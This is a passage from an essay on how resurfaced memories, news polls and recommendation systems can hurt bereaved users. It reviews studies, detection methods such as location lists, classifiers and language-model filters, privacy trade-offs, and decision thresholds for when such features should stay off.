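The favorable findings came from Echo, a smartphone app that Isaacs, Konrad and colleagues (2013) described in *Echoes from the past*. Participants recorded three everyday experiences a day for a month and later wrote about how they felt about them. Their well-being improved, and when they looked back on bad experiences they used more words of acceptance and positive feeling. *Technology-Mediated Memory* (Konrad, Isaacs and Whittaker, 2016) reported another month-long trial, in which 64 people made more than 3,200 recordings and reflections. The benefits lasted, and people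 saw bad events more positively in hindsight than when they had recorded them. They had also described some events more positively when first recording them, because they knew they would see the recordings again.

Two later experiments were less encouraging. The first, reported in *Technology and Reflection* (Konrad, Tucker and colleagues, 2016), had 128 participants and lasted 30 days. Each participant began by writing down 15 good and 15 bad memories from the past year. Three times a day they received a text message prompting them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. Sometimes the software then showed them one of their memories, and they wrote about it and rated their mood again. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in the kind of memory they saw and the mood they had to be in to see it.

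| Memory shown | Mood beforehand | Average change in mood |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | −0.53 |
| Bad | Bad | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Good | Bad | +0.75 |
| Good | Good | +0.04 (not significant) |

A bad memory therefore spoiled a good mood, at least briefly, and a good memory lifted a bad one. Neither kind of memory detectably affected overall well-being, which the researchers measured with three questionnaires before and after the 30 days. But people who saw happy memories while in a bad mood wrote about them more negatively than those who were already in a good mood, which suggests that the bad mood had tainted the memory.

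*What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (Hollis, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) compared people who recorded and reflected on good experiences with people who did the same for bad ones. Only the first group showed improvements in long-term happiness and in rumination, the habit of dwelling on distressing events. Recording and reflecting on extremely negative events reduced well-being.

That last result is probably the most relevant to bereavement, because for most people the death of someone close is an extreme event. But participants in these experiments chose what to record and then wrote about it, while someone who scrolls past a photo in a feed does neither. This difference matters because writing may be what helps people make sense of a bad experience. The bad memories also differed in kind from bereavement; examples from the 30-day study include a hated housemate and a boyfriend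 caught cheating. And because Konrad co-wrote all four papers, they are not independent checks on one another.

The experiments therefore do not show whether seeing a dead parent's picture is good or bad for someone in the long run. A better argument for showing such pictures is that many bereaved people say they want to see them.

### Unwanted content and unwanted framing

The complaints in these studies are about either unwanted content or unwanted framing, which call for different solutions. When the content is unwanted, the person does not want to see the picture at all, however the software presents it. A gentler caption would not help a survivor who opens Facebook and sees the man who beat her. Other people value the picture but object to the framing, such as a cheerful caption or a placement they cannot avoid. The clearest example is the picture of Meyer's daughter, which the software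 surrounded with dancing partygoers.

One way to tell whether a feature should present a picture differently or not show it at all is to ask whether the person would be glad to find it when looking for it. If so, the problem is the framing or timing, and the picture should not be hidden for good. If not, the feature should not show it, even in a plainer presentation. Several people in Lustig's study wanted a middle course, in which Facebook kept sensitive posts in a separate place that they could visit when they felt ready.

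Plain presentation does not always work, even for people who value the picture, since some of Lustig's interviewees found a neutral display cheerful. Lustig and colleagues suggested telling users why the software had chosen a post, so that they would not have to guess. They did not test whether this would make seeing an unwelcome memory any easier.

Timing is harder to get right, because people in similar situations want opposite things, and the date of a death is not enough to predict whether someone will want a reminder on its anniversary. Hannah had planned to post a picture of her sister on the anniversary of her death, and was pleased that Facebook showed her an old post she could share instead of writing a new one. Mark did little more than check his direct messages on the anniversary of his wife's death, partly to avoid Memories.

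The same person's wishes can also change in the months after a loss. In *Afterglow*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) showed a prototype memorial app to 20 people who had lost a pet and asked when they might start using such an app. Five said they would start soon after the death, and ten would wait one to three months. Three were unsure about opening an account but could imagine coming back to read what others had written, and two doubted they were ready for it. Most expected to use it for several months to a year.

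The participants did not want an app that required their attention. One said that having to feed a virtual version of their dog, then getting too busy to do it, would feel like neglecting the animal a second time. The daily tasks that other apps use to bring people back could hurt mourners, even in an app designed for them.

Participants were guessing about their future behavior, and one of the app's designers ran the sessions. The participants were 18 to 35 and mostly women, and the researchers had avoided recruiting people in acute crisis. Grief for a person may follow a different course. But Shi and DiFranzo connect their findings to a broader theory of bereavement, the dual process model, in which mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life, with periods of rest from grief. They also cite Kim and Park's interviews with members of online pet-loss groups,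 who described a "compulsory grief" in which taking part kept them focused on the loss.

If the theory is right, a mourner who welcomes a photo one week may reasonably want none the next, and a one-time setting will soon be out of date. One of Little's participants asked for a switch that people could easily turn on and off depending on how able they felt to deal with the past.

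## How can a system tell that a situation calls for restraint?

Software can recognize an article about a killing fairly well because the evidence is in the text. It is much worse at recognizing that a particular photo would hurt a particular person, unless that person has told it. Methods range from short lists written by a programmer to language models that check every post in a feed, and a simple method is often good enough for a narrow job.

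### Lists of places and words

In April 2022, the technology site 9to5Mac examined the code of Apple's test version of iOS 15.5, the iPhone's operating system, and found a list of "Sensitive Locations" in the Photos app. Photos taken at these places would no longer appear in Memories, a feature that resurfaces a person's own pictures in slideshows. All 12 places were connected to the Holocaust. They included former camps, such as Auschwitz-Birkenau and Dachau, and museums and memorials, such as Yad Vashem and the Anne Frank House.

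Each entry consisted of a latitude, a longitude and a radius. An iPhone normally stores the coordinates of each photo it takes, so the app can check whether a photo falls inside one of 12 circles without having to recognize what it shows. The check is predictable and takes little computation, and it prevents a slideshow from setting pictures of a gas chamber to cheerful music. But it misses photos without coordinates, such as scanned prints, and photos from every place that Apple left out, including the sites of other genocides. It can also exclude harmless pictures, because the Berlin Holocaust Memorial is in the middle of the city and people take all sorts of photos nearby.

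Apple did not announce the change. Vilvang (2024), in *Between automated memory and history*, analyzed the 61 comments under 9to5Mac's article and found opinion divided. One commenter loved his pictures of Dachau for their message of "never again" and didn't mind when they appeared. Another wanted an option to turn the block off, and suggested more fitting music or a slightly hidden category for such photos. Vilvang noted that companies usually moderate how people see other people's material, whereas Apple was filtering users' own pictures by one standard for everyone.

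The commenters were readers of a technology site, and some were joking or arguing, so their comments are weak evidence of what iPhone owners in general think. The block also does little harm, since the photos stay in the library. The most useful comments came from people who wanted to add places of their own. One named a hospital, because of an accident. Apple can list places that are painful for almost everyone, but the places that hurt a mourner most are often ordinary, like a hospital or a stretch of road, and only the mourner can identify them.

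Lists of words work in a similar way. Gmail once showed no ads beside emails that had at least one word from a list of sensitive terms for about every 167 other words, according to Higgins's *New York Times Turns Ads Off On 'Sensitive' Stories* (2015). A two-line message about a death would easily reach that threshold, but a 400-word email about travel plans that mentions a funeral once would not. Word lists also confuse different senses of a word, as Facebook's software did with "selamat" after the Lombok earthquake. Still, a crude list would have caught the post containing "killed" and "sad day" that Facebook put in Andrew Katz's Year in Review.

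### What users declare and what their actions imply

By 2016, Facebook filtered On This Day memories in two ways. It applied users' lists of excluded people and dates everywhere the feature appeared, including notifications. It also automatically left out memories that involved former partners or blocked people, or that the user had already dismissed. Facebook described the automatic filters only for memories shown in News Feed, so someone who opened the separate On This Day page may still have seen memories of a former partner.

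A declared filter can catch a contamination sequence because the user knows what has happened since. But a filter on a person hides only posts that the software can link to that person, for example through a tag, and a six-year-old has no account to tag. A filter on a date hides everything from that day, including good memories, but leaves pictures from the rest of the year visible.

The automatic filters require no effort, but each one depends on something the user has done. Facebook did not explain how it identified former partners. If it relied on relationship status, it would have missed couples who never listed one. Blocking clearly shows that someone wants no contact, but few people would think to block a parent who has died, and dismissing a memory removes only that memory.

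Newer tools let people describe what they want in their own words, and a language model applies the description. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that users often fail to foresee gaps and edge cases when they describe a feed. The researchers built an interactive interview that asks about these, and participants significantly preferred the resulting Bluesky feeds to feeds based on their own unaided descriptions. The study was not about grief, but grieving users probably have the same problem. Someone who asks for no pictures of a dead brother may not think to mention his dog or his car. An interview could ask about these, though a person in the first weeks of mourning may not want to answer.

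### Flags set by editors

On a news site, someone has usually read an article before it appears and can mark it as sensitive. In March 2015, after a Germanwings airliner crashed in the French Alps, Parker Higgins of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a tag named "ad_sensitivity" with the value "noads" in the source code of a New York Times story about the crash. A Times spokeswoman confirmed to Nieman Lab that editors could select a field in the publishing software to remove the ads from a story (*An ad blocker for tragedies*, 2015).

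Other newsrooms had similar switches. BuzzFeed's removed the bar of related content, so its main story on the crash did not promote an item about people trying Lunchables for the first time. CNN's removed the ads that play before videos. A switch like BuzzFeed's could also turn off a poll.

An editor can recognize a sensitive story that contains none of the usual words, and flagging it takes seconds. Deciding where a tragedy ends is harder. Mike Toppo of CNN questioned whether a discussion of flight safety some days after a crash needs the same treatment as footage of the wreckage. Editors can also forget to flag a story, and no newsroom could read billions of social media posts. A flag also works only if every system that displays the article checks for it. A flag on the Guardian's article about Lilie James would have kept Microsoft's poll generator off only if Microsoft had received the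 flag with the article and built the generator to check for it.

During a breaking event, publishers may not have time to mark individual stories. Taboola, which supplies recommendations to news sites, offers publishers a button that pauses homepage personalization across a whole site. Taboola's *HP4U kill switch* gives a natural disaster as an example of when to press it. Facebook did something similar when it turned off its balloons locally after the earthquake. Such a switch also removes harmless recommendations, and someone has to be at work to press it.

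### Detectors that learn from examples

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to estimate whether a new item belongs to a category. In *Tending Unmarked Graves*, Jiang and Brubaker (2018) built classifiers to detect that the owner of a social media profile had died. They used 870,326 comments from the MySpace profiles of 2,688 dead people, some written before the death and some after. Comments written after the death averaged 49 words, compared with 23 before, and had more than five times the proportion of sad words.

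"Miss" was the second most common word in the comments written after a death, behind "love," but was not in the top five before the death. In Konrad's analysis of Facebook memories, the same word was associated with more sharing, so a word that signals a death can also raise a memory's ranking.

A detector's recall is the share of sensitive items that it finds, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. As a baseline, Jiang and Brubaker tried a rule that looked only for the word "rip." Its recall was 78%, and its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.74, implying a precision of about 70%. One of their earlier classifiers, which used many words and phrases, had an F1 score of 0.84. Their later classifiers could detect a death from the first few comments after it, and also did well on text from Facebook memorial groups and newspaper obituaries.

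Speed matters because the other ways of learning that a user has died are slow. Most platforms wait for a relative to report the death, which is painful and often delayed. Google lets users choose contacts to notify if their account goes unused, by default for three months, but people abandon accounts for many reasons besides death.

Facebook uses detection of this kind. In *Making It Easier to Honor a Loved One on Facebook*, Sandberg (2019), then the company's chief operating officer, wrote that AI helped keep dead people out of birthday reminders and event suggestions when nobody had yet asked Facebook to memorialize their profiles. WHYY's *Facebook promises to stop asking you to wish Happy Birthday* reports that a spokesperson said only that the company would look at a variety of signals. Neither account gives the system's error rate.

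Detectors like these would not have helped Eric Meyer. As Jiang and Brubaker point out, the photo in his Year in Review was not linked to a profile of his daughter. An image classifier might have analyzed the photo itself. Such programs can learn to recognize a coffin or a wrecked car, but most pictures of people who have died show them alive and well.

Classifiers also need labeled examples and tend to do worse where a company has few of them. For example, Facebook's topic classifiers had weak coverage in some countries. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) assembled two public datasets that could help. One combines ratings of 32,604 films from the recommendation site MovieLens with warnings from the site Does the Dog Die?, where volunteers vote on questions such as whether a parent dies in a film. The other covers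 306,111 works of fan fiction, with warnings taken from users' tags.

The film collection has 137 kinds of warning. A warning counts as present if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and absent if at least 75% are "no." By that standard, a parent dies in 3,743 of the films, a child dies in 2,167 and someone dies by suicide in 1,840. The main weakness is that nobody had voted on about 79% of the possible pairs of a film and a warning. A developer who treated those blanks as "no" would train a detector to overlook deaths.

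Kovacs and colleagues also tested whether recommendation programs push people toward sensitive material. For each warning, they divided the share of a person's top 100 recommendations that carried it by the share of the person's history that did, then subtracted one. If a parent dies in 10% of the films someone has rated and in 15% of those recommended, the amplification is 0.15 / 0.10 − 1 = 50%. Among 1,000 randomly chosen film users, simply recommending the highest-rated films produced the most amplification. The personalized program recommended a smaller share of films with warnings than people had in their histories.

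This is evidence that personalization doesn't always make exposure worse. But the program learned from star ratings, which record whether people liked a film, so we can infer little from the result about systems trained on clicks or comments.

### Filtering with a language model

A warning label describes a film or post, but people differ in what upsets them. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DiscomfortFilter, a browser extension designed to address this on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Users write rules in ordinary language, and a language model compares each recommended post with every active rule. The extension hides any post that matches a rule.

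The tool also helps people think of rules. Each time a user clicks on a post, the tool pairs it with another that was on the screen but ignored. The language model works out which features might explain the choice, and the tool adds them to a ranked profile of the user's apparent interests. A chatbot then describes this profile, asks what is wrong or unwelcome in it, and proposes rules for the user to approve. It can also explain which posts the tool has hidden, so users can correct its mistakes.

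One participant noticed that Zhihu had wrongly classed her as interested in relations between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and told the tool to hide the subject. The tool then also hid material from a novel she liked, so she added an exception for fiction.

Twenty-four people used the tool for a week. On average it checked 1,093 posts per person and hid 124. Each participant then judged ten random posts that it had hidden and ten that it had shown:

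| | Discomforting | Not discomforting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 173 | 67 |
| Shown | 32 | 208 |

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 72.1% (173 of 240) and a recall of 84.4% (173 of 205). The recall figure is too high because participants judged equal numbers of hidden and shown posts, although the tool had shown almost eight times as many as it hid. About 13% of the shown posts in the sample were discomforting. At that rate, the 969 posts shown to an average participant would have included roughly 129 discomforting ones, while the tool correctly hid about 89. Its recall in everyday use would then be around 41%. Some of the missed posts may not have been covered by any rule, which would be a failure to foresee the problem rather than a failure of the model.

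All the participants still preferred the tool to Zhihu's "Not Interested" button. They could switch rules on and off, which would suit mourners whose wishes change from week to week, though three found a long list of rules tedious to manage.

In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots that recommend films respect a person's sensitivities. They took real requests from Reddit, had a language model assign each user one of 20 sensitivities, and inserted a matching sentence, such as "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please."

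Each film then received a risk score between 0 and 1 for that sensitivity:

risk = max(severity, trigger)

Severity is a weighted average of parental-guidance ratings for things like violence and frightening scenes. The trigger is 1 if the website Does the Dog Die? lists something in the film that the person wants to avoid, and 0 otherwise. A film in which a dog dies therefore scores 1 for someone who wants to avoid harm to animals, however mild its other ratings. Any score of 0.66 or more counted as a violation.

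Among the top five films recommended by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model since overtaken by newer ones, 35% were violations. A much smaller model trained for the task reduced this to 1.2%, but its top ten included somewhat fewer of the films that Reddit users had suggested (11.1%, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2).

This is good evidence that a model can learn to act on a stated sensitivity, but much weaker evidence about detecting an unstated one, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves. In one case, a user had just watched *Manchester by the Sea*, a film about grief, and wanted more like it. The model assigned them a sensitivity to portrayals of mental illness, which nothing in the request suggested. Only 0.29% of the cases concerned pregnancy or infant loss, equivalent to three or four of the 1,212 test conversations.

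Another approach is to make mistakes less harmful. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes DIY-MOD, a tool that blurs or rewrites the upsetting part of a post and leaves the rest. In a study on Reddit, this increased people's sense of control and let them engage with posts they would otherwise have avoided. Blurring seems better suited to mourners than rewriting, since few would want software to alter what a friend wrote about the person who died.

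### When sensitive items are rare

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if sensitive items are rare enough. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 items are sensitive, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Sensitive | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

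Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, or about 4.5%. The detector rarely misclassifies an item, but there are 999 ordinary items for every sensitive one.

If the same detector ran on 100,000 crime news articles, 10,000 of them sensitive, it would find 9,500 of the sensitive ones and wrongly flag 1,800 others, so about 84% of its flags would be correct. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of sensitive items in the test. Jiang and Brubaker's "rip" rule reached about 70% on a collection made up entirely of dead people's profiles. It would do much worse on a network where almost everyone is alive and people also write "rip" about a failed exam.

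The company could send only the 2,093 flagged items to a second check, done by a slower, more careful model or by human reviewers. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would keep about 90 sensitive items and 40 ordinary ones, raising precision to 69%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both checks are likely to misclassify some of the same items, such as a review of a crime novel.

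Whether a precision of 4.5% is acceptable depends on what the system does to the articles it flags wrongly. If 1,998 ordinary articles appear without a poll, hardly anybody will notice. Removing ads is more serious, because publishers depend on the revenue. 404 Media's *Advertisers Don't Want Sites Like Jezebel to Exist* blames software that keeps ads away from articles it judges sad or upsetting for financially crushing news publishers. Jezebel's interim editor in chief, Lauren Tousignant, said the site had been told that advertisers' worries of this kind were among the biggest factors in its closure. A system that costs newsrooms money whenever they report a death gives them a reason to report fewer deaths.

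### Why bereavement is harder to detect than death

Several people can read a text and mostly agree on whether it describes a death, and a developer can train a classifier on their answers. Bereavement is harder to detect because the evidence may be in a private message, or may not be online at all, as with a conversation at a hospital. Even if the software has a record that an account holder has died, it still has to identify which of several hundred friends are grieving. Outside readers can't reliably label examples of bereavement either, because only the person concerned knows the answer.

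Contamination sequences show the limits of content detectors most clearly. A detector that examines only the photo would give the same result for a picture of Rebecca Meyer taken in the spring of 2014 before and after her death that June, because the pixels had not changed. A better image model would describe the smiling child in more detail, but it could not tell from the picture that she later died.

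To recognize that someone in a photo has since died, the software needs information from outside the photo. It could, for instance, detect a death announcement in a father's later posts, match the name to a face, and stop resurfacing pictures of that face. Each step can fail, and the method would miss anyone who never posted about the death. It would also hide pictures from the many bereaved people who want to see them, because it detects the death but not whether the person wants to avoid reminders.

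Some researchers assume that the user's state is already known. *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes recommendations according to how vulnerable a user with suicidal thoughts currently is. It ranks risky items lower and therapeutic ones higher. In simulations, it blocked harmful content at the peak of a crisis with a limited loss of accuracy. But simulations cannot show whether a platform could estimate a real person's state well enough to use the method.

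### The privacy problem

A system that infers bereavement creates a sensitive record the person never chose to provide. A company could use that record to hold back a cheerful slideshow, but it could also use it to sell funeral plans, and the record could leak. People can find much milder inferences intrusive. The woman who told DiscomfortFilter to hide posts about mothers-in-law was uneasy about her privacy as well as annoyed by the posts.

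If a platform infers a death in someone's family and silently stops showing them memories, they cannot correct a mistaken inference. Explaining the change would let them correct it, but it would also reveal how closely the platform has been monitoring them, and the explanation may itself be an unwelcome reminder.

One reply is that detection can take place on the user's own device. With Apple's list, for example, a phone can check whether its photos were taken inside 12 circles on a map without telling Apple who has visited Auschwitz. More complex detectors are harder to keep on a device. DiscomfortFilter stored its data locally, but its 72-billion-parameter language model ran elsewhere. Much smaller models might eventually do the job. Liu and colleagues found that a 3.8-billion-parameter model, given one of their profiles, could match some commercial models at predicting which of four news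 items a person would click, though this is a different task from predicting distress.

Local processing also resolves only part of the objection. In 2021 Apple planned a system to detect child sexual abuse material in iCloud Photos, and dropped it after criticism from the public, security experts and its own employees. Vilvang connects that dispute with Memories because both depend on software that scans personal photos, and critics worried about what a company or government might later make such software look for. Local processing is also less useful for a social network, since posts and comments are already on its servers.

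The other option is to rely on what users declare. This protects privacy better, because people decide what to reveal, and they can correctly report things no detector could find. But almost none of the people Little and Lustig interviewed knew that Facebook's settings existed. Some mourners are also not ready to declare a loss. Sandberg wrote that people had described memorializing a profile as a big step that not everyone is ready for right away.

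Users might find it easier to ask for a pause without having to say that anyone had died. When someone dismisses a photo, the app could offer a button to stop showing that person for now, and keep the choice on the phone. The button would not prevent the first painful photo, but it would give the software a clear instruction.

The privacy objection is much weaker when the content itself is sensitive. A news site can check whether an article describes a killing, and leave out the poll for everyone, without learning anything about its readers.

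## How should a system decide between acting and doing nothing?

A detector can only estimate how likely a context is to be sensitive, so the company running it has to decide what probability is high enough to keep a feature off. This threshold depends on how much good the feature does in an ordinary context and how much harm it does in a sensitive one. Since the harm can be far greater, a feature should often stay off even when the context is probably ordinary.

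### Horvitz's analysis

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, is the classic analysis of when software should act unasked. His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When someone opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

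There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The designer gives each outcome a value. The expected value of acting is the average of the values of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the expected value of doing nothing is calculated the same way. The program should choose the option with the higher expected value. The two are equal at a certain probability that the user wants the service, and the program should act only when the probability is above that threshold.

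The threshold for acting depends on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more disruptive to someone absorbed in another task, so the program should be surer before it interrupts them. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold is lower.

### A threshold for sensitive contexts

Horvitz worked with the probability that the user wants the service. For memories and polls it is easier to use the opposite, the probability p that the context is sensitive. Let b be the benefit of firing in an ordinary context and h the harm of firing in a sensitive one, and count doing nothing as zero. The expected value of firing is then

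(1 − p)b − ph

The feature should fire only if this is above zero, which means that

p < b / (b + h)

Suppose b is 1 and h is 499, so one painful memory does as much harm as 499 pleasant ones do good. The threshold is then 1/500, or 0.2%. The hypothetical detector in the base-rate example had flags that were right only 4.5% of the time, but that is far enough above the threshold to justify silence. If the feature fired on a flagged item, the expected value would be 0.955 × 1 − 0.045 × 499, or about −21.5.

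The exact value of h hardly matters here, because silence is better whenever the harm is more than about 21 times the benefit. Only about 0.005% of the items the detector did not flag were sensitive, so the feature could run on unflagged items.

But if 10% of crime articles are sensitive, the same detector misses 500 of them, and these make up about 0.56% of the articles it leaves unflagged. That share is also above the threshold, so on these numbers a news site should keep polls off all its crime articles and wouldn't need the detector.

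A threshold this low requires accurate probabilities. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a similar rule for AI assistants that offer help unasked, with a threshold based on the penalties for false alarms and missed help. When they compared thresholds without the rest of their system, a plain cutoff of 50% had an F1 score of 0.81, while one calculated from fixed penalties scored 0.47. They attributed the difference to poor calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 2% of the items it gives a 2% chance of being sensitive are in fact sensitive. A company can reduce this problem by having people check a sample of flagged items and using the share that are sensitive instead of the model's estimate.

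The PRISM rule also depends on whether the user is likely to accept an offer of help. Acceptance would be the wrong thing to predict for memories, since people sometimes share a picture because it hurts, as Hannah did.

### Asking the user

Horvitz's middle option is to ask the user. Asking is usually less useful than providing a service the user wants, but less annoying than providing one they don't want. This creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

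Suppose that asking "Would you like to look back at this year?" does 0.5 units of good in an ordinary context and 20 units of harm in a sensitive one. With b and h as before, the feature should fire if the probability of a sensitive context is below about 0.1%, ask if it is between 0.1% and 2.4%, and do nothing above that. On these invented numbers, the system should not ask after a flag that is right only 4.5% of the time, because 4.5% is above the 2.4% threshold.

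Meyer's proposal that Facebook ask before showing a preview fits this analysis well. Asking everyone also helps, because a question sent only to people the software had flagged as possibly bereaved would reveal that they had been flagged.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that takes the initiative, adds that a question has informational value only if the answer can change what happens next. If a company asks people whether they want to see the album and then shows it to those who said no, it has bothered them with both the question and the album.

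### Penalties and gates

Designers can build restraint into a ranking system in two main ways. A penalty subtracts points from an item's score if the item seems sensitive. A gate is a separate step that decides whether a feature may run at all, before the software ranks or generates anything.

In the earlier scoring example, a death announcement scored 1.15 and a holiday photo 0.35. Suppose a company used those scores to choose the cover of a festive album. With a penalty of 0.5, the announcement would still score 0.65 and become the cover. The penalty would have to exceed 0.80 to put the holiday photo first, and an announcement that drew more condolences would need a larger one. A fixed penalty therefore works worst for the deaths that people respond to most. A gate would remove the announcement regardless of its predicted engagement.

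X uses both methods. According to PPC Land, X's software removes posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted keywords before it scores anything, so muting a dead brother's name acts as a gate on posts containing it. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes a "block author" prediction that acts only as a penalty, lowering a post's score when the user seems likely to block whoever wrote it.

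In a draft of its code for protecting children online, the British communications regulator Ofcom tells platforms to keep content out of children's feeds if there are signs that it might belong to the most serious category, which includes suicide and self-harm material. Platforms may show it again if moderators review and clear it. For a second category, which includes violent content, platforms can either exclude the material or give it low prominence.

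Requiring a gate does not guarantee that it will work. LBC reports that in Ofcom surveys taken before and after the duties took effect in July 2025, about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 said they had experienced harmful content online. Ofcom also complained that two companies had not committed to significant changes, so poor detection may not be the only reason the share stayed about the same.

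The main argument for penalties is that they suppress less. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) favors moving harmful posts down a feed rather than deleting them, because this reduces exposure while preserving freedom of expression and a diversity of views. That argument is good for a long feed, where someone can still scroll down to a post the software has misjudged, but weak for a feature with a single slot, where an item that loses first place isn't shown at all.

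A penalty for harm can also have no effect. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that recommends only harmless items to users who sometimes ignore them and find harmful ones elsewhere. The platform maximizes the chance of a click minus a penalty for the chance of harm. The paper proves that if users' tastes stay fixed, the penalty doesn't change the recommendations, however large it is. Users who click a recommendation don't look elsewhere, so the list most likely to get a click is already the safest. A memory feature is different because the harm comes from the recommended item itself, but the proof shows that a company can add a harm penalty to its objective and still recommend exactly the same things.

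Gates may reduce engagement less than companies fear. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, each with 100,000 users. In the second, software scored every English-language post for toxicity as soon as it appeared and hid those scoring 0.70 or more from half the users. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but how often they visited and how much they posted did not change significantly. This result is more relevant to polls and animations than to memories of the dead, which many people want to see.

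A gate needs to work before the feature ever runs. The first trial hid only comments that a user had already reported, and it reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%, probably because many people had seen them before anyone reported them. Microsoft's poll also stayed up until the Guardian complained.

### A penalty system for users at risk of suicide

RankAid, the method that Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues designed for users with suicidal thoughts, is a detailed example of a penalty system. It takes the scores from an ordinary recommendation model and adjusts them:

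new score = max(0, r − αvρ + βvτ)

r is the predicted probability that the user will interact with the item, and v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). The item's risk is ρ and its therapeutic value is τ, both between 0 and 1. The weights α and β control how strong the penalty and the boost are, and the researchers set both to 0.2. If v is zero, the scores don't change.

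The method was tested on a public collection of film ratings. A language model, instructed to act as a clinical psychologist, read each film's title, genres and synopsis and scored its risk and therapeutic value. It gave *Copycat*, a thriller, 0.70 for risk and 0.30 for therapeutic value, and gave *Toy Story* 0.05 and 0.85. For a user in extreme crisis, *Copycat* therefore loses 0.08 points overall and *Toy Story* gains 0.16.

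RankAid relies on some other system to infer v, for example from a user's posts. The researchers simply raised it from 0 to 1 to see how the top ten recommendations changed:

| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG measures how well a ranking matches the ratings people gave, with 1 as a perfect score. It fell by almost a third, which the researchers considered acceptable for the sake of safety.

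In the simulation, a modest penalty and boost cleared the top-ten list of unwanted items, but there were plenty of alternatives because nearly half the films in the collection had the "therapeutic" label. The formula may not always clear the list. With both weights at 0.2, the adjustment can never close a gap in predicted interest of more than 0.4 between two films. Even with a smaller gap, if a user's predicted interest was 0.9 for *Copycat* and 0.6 for *Toy Story*, *Copycat* would still rank higher at the peak of a crisis, by 0.82 to 0.76. The formula also has no option to recommend nothing.

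No one at risk of suicide took part, so the study cannot show whether the new recommendations would help anyone. The same labels guided the ranking and measured its success, so "no harmful films" means only that the list contained none the language model had labeled harmful.

Vulnerability could be very hard to estimate in practice. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, warns that recommendation systems can treat a passing expression of distress as a lasting interest. Behavior that should raise the estimate of someone's vulnerability could then also raise the predicted score of the material that hurts them.

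Bereavement raises a further problem, because RankAid gives each item the same risk for everyone. A similar system for family photos would probably rate a picture of a smiling six-year-old girl as low in risk and high in therapeutic value. If the girl had died, the system would move her picture up her father's list as its estimate of his vulnerability rose.

### Should the rule be absolute?

Some people will object to any such calculation because the people who suffer are not the ones who benefit. With b at 1 and h at 499, the feature should fire when the probability of a sensitive context is 0.1%. Over a million firings, 999,000 people would get a small pleasure and 1,000 would get a painful shock. It is reasonable to think no number of clicks makes up for showing a father a picture of his dead child in a festive frame.

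The numbers are also guesses. It would be hard to weigh a pleasant memory fairly against a painful one, and a company that profits from the feature has a reason to choose a low value for h. A rule that the feature must never run when it might hurt a mourner seems to avoid both problems.

But an absolute rule still needs a detector, and every detector has a cutoff. As Horvitz noted, designers who set a threshold directly are still implicitly assuming some set of values. If a feature stays off above a probability t, the implied ratio of harm to benefit is (1 − t)/t:

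| Feature stays off above | Implied harm, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

A programmer who leaves the cutoff at 50% because it seems neutral is treating a mourner's shock as no worse than a missed holiday photo. This trade-off exists whether or not anyone writes down b and h, but writing them down lets other people see and dispute the numbers.

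Tang and colleagues face the same difficulty. They argue for a hard limit on severe harm that no benefit can override, but they still have to decide what probability of that harm to tolerate. If that probability were set to zero, Facebook would have to stop showing people memories they didn't ask for, because software can almost never rule out the chance that a memory will cause severe harm.

That would be a wrongful suppression for many people, including mourners like Jeremy. Clicks should not count toward b at all, so the objection to trading grief against clicks is right on that point. But the feature's value to its users should count, and some of that value goes to other bereaved people.

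Absolute rules do make sense in two situations, one of which is when the user has already said no. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a strict condition that only an explicit, verified statement can change, so software may not infer consent from someone's clicks. If a woman has excluded her former husband from her memories, the system should not show him again, however much it predicts she would enjoy it.

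The other case is when firing has almost no value to anyone, as with a poll on how a young woman died. Here b is close to zero, and so is the threshold. The calculation and the absolute rule then agree, so a publisher can ban such polls without estimating h.

### Degrees of restraint

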